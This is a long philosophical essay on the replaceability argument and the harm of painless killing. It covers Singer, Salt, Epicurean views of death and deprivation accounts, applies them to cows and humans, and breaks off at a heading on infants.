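# The Replaceability Argument and the Harm of Painless Killing

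## What the replaceability argument says and where it comes from

In moral philosophy, the replaceability argument concludes that killing a being painlessly does no wrong if another being, whose life will be at least as good as the life cut short, comes into existence in its place. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in connection with meat. A farmer who sells a pig for slaughter uses the money and the empty sty to raise the next one, and if nobody bought pork, neither pig would have lived. Peter Singer (2011), in *Taking Life*, a chapter of his textbook *Practical Ethics*, calls this "the replaceability argument" and notes that food writers such as Michael Pollan still revive it to defend eating meat from well-kept animals. An older name, "the logic of the larder", comes from Henry Salt, an early English campaigner for animal rights, who meant it as a criticism.

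If the reasoning about pigs is sound, it also applies to any other being with a life worth living, including humans. Much of the argument's philosophical interest comes from this implication.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. The animal has a good life, with more well-being in it than suffering.
2. The killing is painless, and the animal does not see it coming.
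3. A successor will have a life at least as good as the life that the killing cuts short.
4. The successor would not exist without the killing.
5. Nobody else ends up worse off.
6. A good life created makes up for an equally good life cut short, because what matters is how much well-being there is and not who has it.
7. So killing the animal and replacing it does no wrong.

Steps 1 to 5 are factual claims about a given killing. Step 6 is the moral claim, so anyone who accepts the facts but rejects the conclusion has to deny or qualify step 6.

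The argument requires the killing to be painless and unforeseen in order to separate death from suffering. Almost everyone agrees that tormenting an animal is wrong, so we learn little from a killing that involves terror or pain about whether death itself is the problem. The comparison in step 3 covers only the life the first animal had left, so an old cow with one good year ahead of her is much easier to replace than a calf.

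The successor's dependence on the killing is easy to pass over. If the second animal would have lived anyway, killing the first removes a good life and puts nothing back. For this reason Nicolas Delon (2016), in *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*, exempts wild-caught fish and game that breeds on its own: no fisherman brings the next cod into being by eating this one. On a farm the link runs through money, since the sale of one animal makes it affordable to raise another. (Whether actual farms meet these conditions is a separate matter. Singer, for one, says plainly that factory farms do not.)

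Suppose a cow would live ten more years at 5 units of well-being a year, for a total of 50. A farmer kills her painlessly and replaces her with a cow who has the same prospects. The world loses 50 units and gains 50. If the farmer did this every two years, the cows in that stall would still have 50 units of well-being in total over the decade, but it would be spread over five cows with 10 each.

The example also includes a human with forty more years to live at 10 units of happiness a year, 400 in all. The figures are illustrative, but they make it easier to see how rival views of death and killing evaluate the two deaths differently. The human case also tests the argument. If someone kills her and creates another human with the same prospects, total happiness is again unchanged, but most people who were untroubled by the cow's replacement are troubled by hers.

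### Three questions that run together

People who argue about painless killing often shift between three questions: whether death harms the one who dies, whether killing is wrong, and whether creating somebody else can make up for it. An answer to one does not settle the others.

Someone can believe that death does not harm the one who dies and still object to killing. Delon reports that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, thought the main reason against murder was the terror it spreads among other people. That reason applies even if the dead person has lost nothing. Someone else can believe that death seriously harms the cow and still accept replacing her, because the new cow's life is worth as much as what the old cow lost. A third person can agree that death harms the cow but deny that any new life can make up for it, because the benefit goes to a different cow.

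Delon distinguishes two readings of "making up for it." On the personal reading, the animal that dies benefits overall, because a short happy life is better for it than no life at all. A defender of this reading has to show that existing can be better for an animal than never existing, and that an early death does not undo too much of that benefit. On the impersonal reading, the extra happiness makes the world better, regardless of how the arrangement affects the animal that dies. This requires showing that a benefit to the world can outweigh a harm to somebody in it.

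Popular versions are usually personal. The Prindle Institute (2022), an American ethics centre, reconstructs the logic of the larder roughly as follows: it is generally better to exist than not to exist, and farm animals would not exist if people did not raise them for food, so people benefit these animals by breeding them to be eaten. This argument does not involve replacing one animal with another. As the Prindle Institute points out, it also has the odd consequence that people would be doing something very bad if they gave up meat for another source of food.

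### Whose well-being counts

The impersonal reading fits naturally with utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of well-being over suffering, counting everyone's well-being equally. Hedonism is the view that well-being consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. Classical utilitarianism combines the two. Singer (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Vegetarianism*, describes its aim as minimising pain and maximising pleasure, and points out that many animals feel both, so their feelings count along with ours.

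Utilitarians disagree about whether to count animals that will exist only if we choose to create them. On the total view, we should maximise the sum of well-being, and creating new happy beings is one way to do so. On the prior existence view, we should count only beings who already exist or will exist whatever we choose. A calf due next week counts on both views, but a calf that the farmer will breed only if this year's cow goes to slaughter counts only on the total view.

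In the example, then, a utilitarian who holds the total view enters a loss of 50 for the first cow and a gain of 50 for her successor, and finds nothing to object to. A utilitarian who holds the prior existence view enters only the loss. (Both entries assume that missing ten good years is a loss to the cow in the first place, which some philosophers deny.)

On the total view, Singer says, sentient beings are like receptacles for something valuable, and it does not matter if one breaks so long as the contents pass into another without spilling. The comparison captures what people find chilling about the view, but Singer warns against taking it too literally, since pleasure, unlike a precious liquid, cannot exist apart from whoever is feeling it.

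### From Bentham to Salt

In a passage of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) that Delon quotes, Bentham defends eating animals on the ground that "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse". He argues that animals do not spend their lives dreading what is coming, and that the death they meet at human hands is usually quicker and less painful than the one they would meet in nature. Delon counts this as a version of the replaceability argument, though it is incomplete because Bentham never mentions replacing the animal with another. His defense doesn't need a replacement if he is right that death does not make the animal worse off.

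The next version appeared a century later, in Leslie Stephen's essay *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893). The biologist T. H. Huxley had argued that human ethics must fight against the struggle for existence. Stephen replied that the struggle also includes tacit alliances between species, and gave farming as an example. "The pig has a stronger interest than any one in the demand for bacon," he wrote, adding that there would be no pigs if everyone were Jewish. In his view, the pig dies early but "makes a good bargain of it", because it gets a decent sty and plenty to eat.

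That is the personal reading, but a few lines later Stephen moves to the impersonal one without noting the change. He says that when people exterminate wolves and keep sheep, the planet probably supports more life, and that anyone who is not a pessimist will see this as a gain on balance. Most later readers found the essay in Stephen's 1896 collection *Social Rights and Duties*, which both Salt and Singer quote from.

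By then the line about the pigs was already in circulation. D. G. Ritchie repeated it in *Natural Rights* (1895) while answering an earlier book of Salt's, with the words "it has been well said", and extended it to sheep and cattle. He probably had Stephen in mind, since Stephen's essay had appeared two years before. The general idea is older than either work. In a House of Commons debate on pigeon-shooting in 1883, Sir Herbert Maxwell argued that a blue rock pigeon would rather live and be shot at than not live at all. W. E. Forster answered that the House had to consider a blue rock that existed, not one that did not yet exist.

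Salt built his reply on Forster's retort. In Salt (1896), *Mr Leslie Stephen as Moralist*, he said the argument rests on the fallacy of imagining a choice made before birth, and observed that a father could claim the right to kill and eat his children on the same grounds. Six months later, in Salt (1896), *The Philosopher and the Pig*, he had the pig plead that it never agreed to be butchered in exchange for its life. The same piece parodies Stephen, who passes a butcher's window and congratulates himself on having benefited this pig by eating its predecessor, and on being about to benefit an unborn pig by eating this one. So Salt clearly understood that the argument involves replacing one animal with another, and thought that stating this was enough to make it ridiculous.

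His fullest statement came in Salt (1923), *A Metaphysic of the Larder*, after the Dean of St Paul's, W. R. Inge, had repeated the joke about the pig. Salt argued that we can call an existing creature happy or unhappy, but "of non-existence we can predicate nothing". The pig had no earlier condition for its life to improve on, so breeding it did it no favour, and nobody can claim anything from it in return. Salt (1928), *Benevolence to the Non-Existent*, a letter to *The Spectator* provoked by Arthur Conan Doyle, says more bluntly that there is no such thing as a non-existent animal and that our duties to animals begin at their birth.

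This is a good objection to the bargain, because a bargain needs two parties and before the pig exists there is only one. But it can be challenged. Salt allowed that a living person may feel he would rather have lived than not, and the utilitarian R. M. Hare, Singer's mentor at Oxford, later argued that happy people who are glad to exist must be comparing their existence with a possible non-existence. The objection may also rule out too much. If we can say nothing about non-existence, it is hard to say that a slaughtered pig is worse off than a living one. Salt's answer, as far as he had one, was a passage from the Roman poet Lucretius that he quoted in 1923, which says that whoever has been born must want to go on living while pleasure lasts, but those who were never born miss nothing.

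His objection does not apply to the impersonal reading at all. The claim that a world with a second happy pig contains more happiness than a world without it does not depend on what the second pig was like before it existed.

### Singer changes his mind

Singer sided with Salt in the first edition of *Animal Liberation* (1975), but by *Practical Ethics* (1979) he had changed his position on the main point. Delon attributes the change to the work of Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher who argued in the late 1970s that an act can be wrong even if it harms no one in particular.

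Parfit's case, as Singer retells it, concerns two women. The first is three months pregnant, and her doctor tells her that the fetus has a defect that will make the child's life significantly worse, though still well worth living. A pill with no side effects would cure it. The second woman is not yet pregnant. If she conceives now, her child will have the same defect, and no pill will help, but if she waits three months, she will have a healthy child. The first woman doesn't bother to take the pill, and the second doesn't bother to wait.

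Most people think both women have done wrong, and Singer thinks they have done equal wrong. Yet only the first woman's child has a complaint, because that child could have been healthy. If the second woman had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, and her actual child would never have lived, so she has harmed nobody. If she still acted wrongly, the reason must involve the healthy child she could have had, who will never exist.

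A strict prior existence view excludes that reason. Singer makes the same point with climate policy. Burning cheap fuel now changes who meets whom and which children they have, so the people who live with the damage in later centuries would not have existed under a better policy, and cannot say this one made them worse off. Salt had warned against arguing "from the abyss of the non-existent", and Singer replies, "But why not?" We cannot explain what is wrong with the policy unless we compare the people who will exist with others who might have.

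The case of the two women does not establish replaceability, and Singer claims only that it brings us a step closer. Each woman will have a child regardless, and the choice is about which child, or how healthy the child will be. No one adds an extra happy being to the world, and no one dies. Replaceability also requires that creating a happy being is good in itself, and that this good can cancel a killing. If we share Singer's judgement of the case, it does show that we cannot exclude merely possible beings from ethics on principle, and Salt's reply depended on excluding them.

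Singer tried to exempt from the conclusion beings who are aware of themselves as living over time and want to go on living, which takes a separate argument. He also did not start eating meat. In the 1980 article he accepts that there may be "no direct utilitarian objection" to using some kinds of animals for food in particular circumstances, but says that people who buy their meat from the usual commercial sources are not in those circumstances. His indirect objection is that people who kill animals because they like the taste will come to see them as things to use, and will not look too critically at worse conditions when cheaper meat requires them.

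## The Epicurean view that death harms no one

Epicurus, who taught philosophy in Athens around 300 BC, held that death does not harm the one who dies, because no one is left to be harmed. A utilitarian who holds the prior existence view counts the death of the farmer's cow as a loss, and Epicurus would have disagreed. If he was right, the farmer does the cow no harm that a second cow would have to make up for, and the same goes for whoever kills the woman.

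Epicurus wanted to free people from the fear of death, not to excuse killing. He thought this fear made them miserable for no reason.

### Epicurus's argument

In a few lines of the *Letter to Menoeceus*, written to a follower, Epicurus argues that death is no concern of ours because "all good and evil lie in sensation" and sensation ends with death. His best-known line comes shortly afterwards. In an English version of Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum*, it reads "when we are, death is not come", and once death has come, we no longer exist.

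In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002), an entry he has since revised, the philosopher Steven Luper spells the reasoning out in nine steps. They reduce to four:

1. Pleasant experiences are the only things that are good for us in themselves, and painful ones the only things that are bad for us in themselves.
2. Anything else is good or bad for us only if it makes us have such experiences.
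3. Being dead is not an experience and does not make us have any.
4. So being dead is neither good nor bad for us.

The Epicurean conclusion applies only to being dead. It is consistent with dying being very painful, since dying happens to a living creature. This limit hardly matters for the replaceability argument, which already assumes a painless killing.

Step 1, hedonism, does not lead to the conclusion on its own. John Broome (2008), in *What is your life worth?*, says that Epicurus's hedonism implies the opposite, that death normally harms you. If pleasure is the only good, a life with forty more pleasant years contains more good than the same life without them, so someone who dies early ends up with less. Epicurus needs step 2 to block that comparison by counting only what an event produces in us, not what it prevents.

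Luper thinks step 2 is false, since a general anaesthetic benefits a surgical patient by preventing pain, whether or not it leads to any pleasure later. If the same drug makes someone sleep through a joyful occasion, it is bad for him because of what he misses. The point applies to animals too, since a vet who sedates a cow before operating benefits the cow.

An Epicurean can reply that the patient and the cow exist throughout the operation, so it can go better or worse for them. But then he has to say that a vet who puts down a cow in incurable agony does her no good, even though there is less pain in the world afterwards, and people who have taken a dying dog to the vet will find that hard to believe.

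### Felt harms and existing victims

Epicurus's few lines support two requirements, and his defenders do not always say which they mean. According to the felt-harm requirement, nothing harms you unless you feel it as unpleasant. According to the existing-victim requirement, nothing harms you unless you exist when it happens. For example, if a man's friends slander him behind his back and he never finds out, the felt-harm requirement implies that he is unharmed, because he feels nothing. The existing-victim requirement leaves open whether the slander harms him, because he exists when it happens.

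The American philosopher Stephen Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, defends a position between these two. He requires only that the victim be *able* to experience the harm at some time. His argument has three basic premises:

- A state of affairs is bad for someone only if that person can experience it at some time.
- A person can experience only what begins before his death.
- A person's being dead does not begin before his death.

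It follows that nobody can experience being dead, and so being dead is not bad for anyone who is dead. The last premise is true by definition, so only the other two need defending.

Rosenbaum defends the requirement that harms be experienceable by imagining someone who has never been able to hear and never will. If an orchestra plays Mozart atrociously and the sound cannot affect her in any way, the performance is not bad for her. He thinks the best explanation is that she cannot experience it. The dead cannot experience anything. He also argues that we can experience only what begins before our death, because experiencing something involves at least undergoing its effects, and effects come after their causes. A person must therefore still exist once the thing has begun. He does not require awareness, since someone exposed to low-level radiation undergoes it without noticing.

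The concert is a weak example because it shows only that a bad thing does no harm if it cannot reach you. The usual complaint about death is that *good* things can no longer reach you. If the orchestra had played superbly, we might well say that the deaf woman was missing something.

### The undiscovered betrayal

The modern debate began with *Death* (1970), in which Thomas Nagel asked what else we would have to give up if we accepted Epicurus's assumptions. Suppose a man's friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him, but treat him politely to his face. If only felt harms count, none of this is a misfortune for him as long as he never suffers from it. Nagel finds that incredible. He thinks discovering a betrayal hurts us because betrayal is bad, so the badness cannot consist in the hurt.

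This is a serious problem for the felt-harm requirement, but not for Rosenbaum, who points out that the betrayed man could have found out, so he was able to experience the betrayal. John Martin Fischer therefore changed the story, as Taylor Cyr recounts in *How Does Death Harm the Deceased?*. In Fischer's version, the friends employ a man called White, who can stop anyone who tries to tell the victim. The victim now cannot find out, but he seems no better off than in the original story.

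An Epicurean can deny that the betrayed man is harmed in either version. Or he can grant the harm and fall back on the existing-victim requirement, which the betrayed man meets and a dead man does not. In response to the second reply, Nagel describes an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian keeps him fed and dry, and he does not mind his condition. We pity the adult he used to be, although that adult arguably no longer exists. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that the case persuades us because the damaged man is still there to pity. In later work, Cyr notes, she conceded that if Virgil's executors had burned the *Aeneid*, as he is said to have asked, this would plausibly have changed what his life amounted to.

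Epicureans deny that too. Fischer calls the result a stalemate, and another story seems unlikely to break it, because it would either include a survivor, which makes it unlike death, or assume the point in dispute. Rosenbaum is untroubled by the conflict with common sense, since Epicurus set out to correct it.

These cases also depend on friendship, reputation and achievement. Someone could accept all of them and still believe that a creature with no such concerns can be harmed only through its feelings, so the anaesthetic case is a better test for a cow.

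### When is death bad for the dead?

If death harms the cow, we should be able to say when it harms her. Before she dies, her death has not happened, and afterwards she no longer exists. Those who think death is a harm have tried nearly every possible answer, and Luper reviews them.

Julian Lamont places the harm at the moment of death, when the loss becomes certain. But if you catch flu on Monday and fall ill on Thursday, you are worse off on Thursday. George Pitcher places the harm earlier. On his view, if a man will die in June with his book unfinished, his coming death already makes him worse off in March, while he is working on it. This view depends on treating a defeated desire as bad in itself, which a hedonist will not do, and it does little to explain how death harms an animal that makes no plans.

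Neil Feit and Ben Bradley hold that death harms its victim after death, during the years the victim would otherwise have enjoyed. The Epicurean asks how anyone can be badly off while not existing, and Luper agrees with the Epicurean on this point. He thinks a corpse, like a bag of concrete, has no level of well-being, not even zero.

Nagel declines to give the harm a definite date. He says that Bach had more life than Schubert, but we don't think Shakespeare has by now suffered more death than Proust. A misfortune can consist in the contrast between what happened to someone and what could have happened, and that contrast has no obvious date. Fred Feldman goes further and treats it as a timeless truth. The cow's actual life contains less good than the longer life she would have had, and this fact has no date, just as the fact that six is less than seven has none.

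Feldman's answer seems the hardest for an Epicurean to rebut. The Epicurean can insist that every harm makes its victim worse off at some particular time, as toothaches and bankruptcies do, but that claim is what is in dispute. Broome accepts that there is no time at which death harms you and still holds that it harms you.

### The time before birth

Salt quoted Lucretius in defence of the pig. The poem he quoted, *De Rerum Natura*, which William Ellery Leonard translated into English in 1916, also contains an argument that would have been less use to Salt. Lucretius says that those of us who were not yet born felt no distress when Rome and Carthage fought for control of the world, and that it will be the same when we are dead. His argument is that not existing before birth was not bad for us, and being dead does not differ from it in any way that matters, so being dead is not bad for us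 either.

Feldman says that if an early death deprives us of good years, so does a late birth, and we should learn to regret both. Cyr finds this hard to accept, and most philosophers who reply to the argument look instead for some difference between the time before birth and the time after death.

Nagel argued that a person who dies at thirty could have died later but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been a different person. Only his early death therefore deprives him of time. Rosenbaum answers that if the date of our birth is essential to who we are, the date of our death should be too. This doesn't seem to follow, since we can imagine one man's life continuing in several ways from the same beginning. Fischer has a better objection to Nagel's argument, which Nagel himself came to doubt. If a clinic froze a fertilised egg and thawed it decades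 later, the person who grew from it could have been born sooner.

Frederik Kaufman tried to rescue it by focusing on the self that memories and character make up. If I had been raised a century earlier, I would have had a different self in that sense, whereas a longer life would only add to the self I have. But people do regret missing things that would have changed them. A child who got no schooling would have become a rather different adult with it, and can still be worse off for having missed it.

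Fischer and Anthony Brueckner appeal to our attitudes instead. They imagine that you wake in a hospital that is testing a drug which gives an hour of intense pleasure and then erases the memory of it. The nurse isn't sure whether you had your hour yesterday or will have it tomorrow. Almost everyone hopes it will be tomorrow. We care about future pleasures and hardly at all about past ones, so death, unlike a late birth, deprives us of something we care about. Lucretius could accept this but ask whether the preference is rational. Fischer and Brueckner now say that it is. One reason, which Luper supplies, is that we have projects under way and can continue them only if we have more time in the future.

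That reason works well for people, but it is much less clear whether it applies to a cow, who has no projects and, as far as we know, no attitude toward not existing before birth or after death.

### What follows for killing

On the Epicurean view, neither death in the example harms its victim, whereas someone who counts lost happiness would put the harm at 50 for the cow and 400 for the woman. The farmer who leaves the stall empty has harmed his cow no more than the farmer who fills it, so the killing is harmless even without a replacement. The view fully supports Bentham's remark that the animals we eat are "never the worse". But it also implies that the woman is never the worse, and nothing in the view itself makes her death graver than the cow's.

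The zeros measure only harm *to the victim*. Rosenbaum says that his conclusion leaves open whether someone's being dead could be bad without being bad for that person. An Epicurean could therefore also hold the total view, and say that the cow loses nothing but that a world with an empty stall contains 50 fewer units of well-being. By that measure, the woman's death is worse than the cow's by 350 units. This position suits a defender of replaceability, because death does not harm the victim and a successor restores the total, but the same reasoning applies to people exactly as it does to cattle.

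### Can an Epicurean condemn murder?

Most people would say that murder is wrong mainly because it harms the victim, but an Epicurean, who believes that death harms no one, has to explain why it is wrong in some other way.

An Epicurean might try to explain why killing the woman is wrong by appeal to her wish to go on living, which her killer overrides. But if defeating a wish counts as a harm even when no one feels it, the first two steps of Epicurus's argument fail, as Luper observes. The Epicurean can say instead that the killer wrongs her without harming her, by treating her decision about her own life as if it counted for nothing. This avoids the timing puzzle, since she exists when the killer ignores her decision. It also distinguishes her from the cow, if cows have no wish about whether they go on living. But the Epicurean must then explain why respecting a wish matters so much when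 defeating it does her no harm.

A stronger Epicurean objection to killing is that it causes fear, since fear hurts and Epicureans count pain as bad. Epicurus thought the dread of death groundless. Rosenbaum compares it with dreading a root canal. The dental patient has two bad experiences, the dread and the drilling, while the person who dreads being dead has only the dread. That dread is still a reason not to frighten people. It was Bentham's main reason against murder, and it explains why killing people is usually worse than killing cattle, which don't learn about killings elsewhere. But it is no reason against secretly and painlessly killing someone whom nobody will miss. It would also weaken as more people accepted Epicurus's teaching and stopped fearing death, so a town of convinced Epicureans would have less reason to forbid murder than any other town.

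An Epicurean must also regard mourners as partly confused about their grief. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Luper concludes that if death does the dead no harm, mourners are grieving only for themselves, like a collector who has lost a treasured stamp.

The ancient Epicureans relied mostly on rules. Hermarchus, who led the school after Epicurus, explained how laws against killing arose, and the philosopher Porphyry reported his account centuries later in a book against eating meat. M. J. Boyd (2009) argues in *Porphyry, De Abstinentia I 7–12* that Porphyry seems to preserve Hermarchus's actual words. In Thomas Taylor's translation, which wbernys (2026) reproduces in *Quotes by Hermarchus*, the first lawgivers declared manslaughter unholy out of concern for "the association of life", meaning what people need to live together. These laws do not cover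 animals because animals cannot enter an agreement not to kill.

So Hermarchus can rank a human death above a cow's, and he can condemn the secret murder because it breaks a rule that everyone needs. People to whom death is nothing would presumably still want this rule, because violence and constant insecurity are painful. But the rule protects the woman because she belongs to a community that benefits from it. Like cows, infants cannot make agreements, and they would owe their protection to the adults who care about them.

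Modern Epicureans have tried to explain the wrongness of killing in terms of the victim. David Hershenov accepts that more life would be good, but not that being dead is bad. He says that killing is wrong because it prevents the victim from getting the benefit of more life. But if a missed benefit counts against killing, it is hard to see why it should not also count against death, which causes the victim to miss it. Mikel Burley proposes that the wrongness of killing is a basic moral certainty that needs no justification. But most of us are equally sure that killing dust mites is fine, so something about people must explain the difference. It is also odd to demand a justification for the belief that death is bad but not for the belief that killing is wrong.

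An Epicurean might do better to appeal to doubt about whether death harms the victim. A hunter who cannot tell whether the shape in the bushes is a deer or a person has a reason not to shoot, even if it turns out to be a deer. Similarly, nobody has conclusively proved that death is harmless, so even a convinced Epicurean has some reason, for the victim's own sake, not to kill. Daniel Rubio's *Death's Shadow Lightened* already describes the Epicurean position in a milder form, in which death does either no harm or only ordinary harm.

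The strength of this reason depends on the degree of doubt, and it is fair to object that a very confident Epicurean would have very little reason to hold back. Suppose he allows a one in ten chance that he is wrong and that death costs its victim whatever happiness was still to come. He should then multiply the harm by that chance, which gives 5 units for the cow and 40 for the woman. Her death is again worse than the cow's, and the farmer must again justify a possible loss to his cow.

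## The view that death harms by taking away future good

Most philosophers who think Epicurus was wrong accept the deprivation account, on which death harms its victim by the amount of good life it takes away. Stephan Blatti, in *Death's Distinctive Harm*, describes this consensus among writers who still disagree about who suffers the harm and when. On this account, death is not bad in itself. Sun Demirli (2025), in *The Cost of Dying*, holds that even life has value only through the experiences, relationships and projects it makes possible, and that death is a misfortune because it takes these away.

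### Measuring the loss

The account comes with a formula:

*harm of death = lifetime well-being had the being lived on − lifetime well-being given the death*

Lifetime well-being is how good a whole life is for the one who lives it. Suppose the farmer's cow is five years old and has had 5 units of well-being in each year so far. If he kills her now, her life contains 25 units. If he lets her live out her ten remaining years, it contains 75, so death costs her 50. If the woman is thirty-five and has had 10 units a year, her totals are 350 and 750, and death costs her 400. The years already lived appear in both totals and cancel out, which leaves only the future that each of them would have had. (This assumes that we can find the value of a life by adding up its years, which not everyone accepts.)

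The result depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the cow has a hidden disease that would have killed her painlessly in a month, slaughter today deprives her of less than half a unit. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Luper imagines a woman called Hilda who dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five years of suffering. At 10 units for a good year and minus 10 for a bad one, she loses 200 units. If the 25 years would have been bad and the last five good, death spares her a net 200 units and so benefits her, as it does a cow in incurable agony.

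On this account, the size of the harm depends on the alternative to which the death is compared. Suppose a farmer sends a cow to slaughter on Monday and would otherwise have sent her on Tuesday. Choosing Monday over Tuesday deprives her of one day of life, but the decision to slaughter her at all deprives her of ten years. The farmer therefore can't minimize the harm of that decision by pointing out that she would have died on Tuesday anyway.

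The formula leaves open what makes a life good. Fuller (2022) points out in *How bad, if at all, is death for nonhuman animals?* that a hedonist can count pleasures, and someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what we want can count satisfied desires. Others can add goods such as meaningful relationships. A cow with ten good years ahead of her seems to have something to lose on any of these theories.

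### Losses that nobody feels

Nothing in the formula requires pain, so a painless killing can still harm. Peter Carruthers (1992) offers a parallel in *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing*. A rich uncle you have never heard of leaves you millions, and a lawyer cheats you out of them. You never find out, so you never miss the money, but the lawyer has still harmed you by depriving you of things you would have enjoyed.

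The cheated heir is a better model for the cow's death than Nagel's undiscovered betrayal, which counts as a harm only if something besides the victim's experiences matters. Carruthers thinks nothing else does. He imagines a husband who never learns of his wife's affair and whose marriage does not suffer from it, and concludes that she may have wronged him but has not harmed him. The cheated heir and the slaughtered cow both have fewer enjoyments than they would have had, so someone who believes that only experiences matter can still count a painless death as a harm.

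An Epicurean will point out that the heir, unlike the dead cow, still exists, and a deprivationist can fall back on Feldman's timeless comparison.

The formula may also count too many things as harms. If a stranger decides to give you his winning lottery ticket but dies of a stroke before he can hand it over, you would have been far richer had he lived, but it sounds wrong to say that his death harmed you. Most of us would also have had better lives if we had been geniuses, but we don't think that not being geniuses harmed us. Luper reports Kai Draper's suggestion that missing a good doesn't harm us when we were very unlikely to get it. He also observes that the comparison works well for losses, such as the loss of one's arms, and less well for some things that people never had. The cow's death would still count as a harm under both restrictions, because she already has her life, and a healthy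 cow would very probably keep it if the farmer left her alone.

### Good moments without a good life

Ben Bradley (2015), in *Is Death Bad for a Cow?*, applies the account to animals in a short argument:

1. A death is bad for the one who dies if, and only if, it reduces the victim's lifetime well-being.
2. Some cows' deaths reduce their lifetime well-being.
3. So death is sometimes bad for a cow.

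The claim about cows requires only that pleasure is one of the things that make a life go well, that cows feel it, and that some cows would have had more pleasure than pain if they had lived longer. Bradley's argument doesn't require cows to make plans or understand death, and he often grants his opponents' low opinion of cows' minds to show that the argument still works.

The American philosopher David Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, denies that a cow has any lifetime well-being for death to lower. His argument starts with two human lives. One begins in deprivation and rises through struggle to success and a peaceful retirement, while the other begins in bliss and slides into misery. Even if the good and bad moments in the two lives match exactly, but come in a different order, most people would think the rising life better.

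Velleman explains this by saying that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. If a politician wins office after years of failure, those years turn out to have been worthwhile. If he wins the lottery instead and retires, they were wasted, even if he is just as well off from day to day. So how well off someone is at each moment doesn't determine how good her life is as a whole, which already makes the figure of 400 for the woman suspect. On this view, deciding when to die is like deciding how to end a story, so a patient can reasonably accept death with some good weeks left, or refuse it even when only hardship lies ahead.

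Velleman assumes that a cow cannot think of herself as lasting through time, and so cannot care which sequence of good and bad moments she gets. He adds that nothing can be good in itself for a creature that lacks the capacity to care about it. A cow can care about the grass she is eating, so that moment can be good for her, but she cannot care about having ten years of such moments. Adding up her good moments would also require a rule for how much a second moment adds to the first, and nothing in her point of view supports one rule over another, not even the rule that two equally good moments are worth twice as much as one.

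He concludes that a cow's good moments do not add up to 50, zero, or any other total, so there is no total for her death to reduce. There is also no moment at which the dead cow is badly off. In his words, "death can harm a person, but it cannot harm a cow."

Bradley replies by comparing two futures for the same cow. In one, somebody tortures her constantly until she dies, and in the other she is happy and free. If her well-being at different moments does not add up, the happy future is no better for her than the torture. He thinks this cannot be right, and it is hard to disagree. Vets rely on such comparisons when they give a cow a painful injection to spare her weeks of illness. If Velleman were right, a vet could say that the injection makes one moment worse and many others better, but not that it is good for the cow overall.

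A year of torture is worse for a cow than a day of it, even if she cannot conceive of either. If bad days accumulate for her, it would be strange if good ones did not. This counts against a defender of Velleman who lets us rank two futures of the same length but refuses to compare a long life with a short one, which is the comparison we need for death. At most, Velleman's argument casts doubt on the exact figure of 50, because that figure assumes that the cow's tenth good year adds as much as her first, and we have no way to check that.

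Bradley also explains why the principle about caring seemed plausible. A story of redemption is good because of how its parts fit together, and perhaps only someone who can think about her whole life can benefit from living one. Other wholes are good because their parts are. Happiness is good for a school class because it is good for each pupil, even if no pupil cares about the class as a whole. A cow's life could likewise be good for her because its parts are.

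Velleman had anticipated this kind of reply. He objected that a rule for combining moments is itself a judgement about what is good for the cow, so it should have to meet the same test as any other such judgement. His objection fails because his test gives the wrong result for the tortured cow, though the school class example doesn't show this, since a class is not a creature with a point of view.

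### Wanting to stay alive

Other critics accept that the cow would have had a better life if she had lived longer, but deny that this is enough to make her death bad for her. They draw on a distinction from *The Makropulos Case* (1973), an essay on the tedium of immortality by the philosopher Bernard Williams.

Some desires are conditional on being alive. Gorman (2016) gives the example of wanting to keep wearing youthful clothes if one lives into one's nineties. That desire gives no reason to live that long, just as wanting to eat whenever one is hungry gives no reason to stay alive. A categorical desire, such as the wish to finish a book, does give a person a reason to stay alive in order to satisfy it.

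Death can frustrate only categorical desires, not desires that are conditional on being alive. In Fuller's example, Greg wants a nap this afternoon if he is sleepy. If he is sleepy and cannot nap, that is bad for him. If he is not sleepy, his desire lapses and he is no worse off. Death makes desires that are conditional on being alive lapse in the same way.

Christopher Belshaw concludes that death is bad only for those who have a categorical desire when they die. He thinks animals have none, because only a rational, self-conscious being that knows it will die can treat a desire as a reason to go on living. In his view, an animal that struggles in a trap is acting on instinct. Ruth Cigman made a similar argument in 1981. This view implies that death is bad for the woman but not for the cow, which fits how most people treat them.

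Bradley doubts that cows lack categorical desires. Suppose a cow is walking towards some grass when a cannonball kills her. She just wanted the grass, and it would be odd to say that she wanted it *on condition that she was still alive*. Attaching a condition to a desire seems to take more thought than having the desire, so if cows have simple minds, we should expect their desires to be categorical.

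Fuller points out that Belshaw and Bradley start from opposite assumptions. Belshaw treats a desire as conditional unless its holder sees it as a reason to live, while Bradley treats it as categorical unless its holder attaches a condition. Fuller thinks it is better to challenge Belshaw on his own terms, and cites chimpanzees that make tools in advance for catching termites, and others that were subdued for days after an old female died. The evidence about cows is weaker. Farmers had taken several calves from Clarabelle, a rescued dairy cow, and she gave birth to her next one in tall grass, apparently to hide it. But hiding a newborn may be instinctive, and even if Clarabelle planned it, she was thinking about losing her calf, not about her own death.

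The argument has a more basic problem even if all of a cow's desires are conditional. If satisfied desires make a life go well, death deprives the cow of every satisfaction she would have had in the next ten years. Bradley allows that frustrating a desire may be worse than making it lapse, but either way the cow does not get what she would have enjoyed.

He has to explain why death seems to be no loss to a bedridden woman who is tired of living and wants painkillers only if she is going to be alive. He answers that she wants the painkillers only to end her pain, which death would also do. The cow wants grass, or the taste of it, for its own sake, and she would not get that by dying.

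Counting only the desires that someone has at the moment of death also seems unjustified. Carruthers describes a man called David who has temporary fits of severe depression. David has no wish to go on living today but will be himself again tomorrow, and it would be absurd to say that his present lack of desire makes it all right to kill him. If we counted only present desires, we might have to feed a hungry dog but be free to kill it once it had eaten and fallen asleep. Animal Ethics, an advocacy organisation, makes the related point that an animal with no desire to stay alive can still have good experiences, but only if it stays alive.

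### What the argument implies for infants

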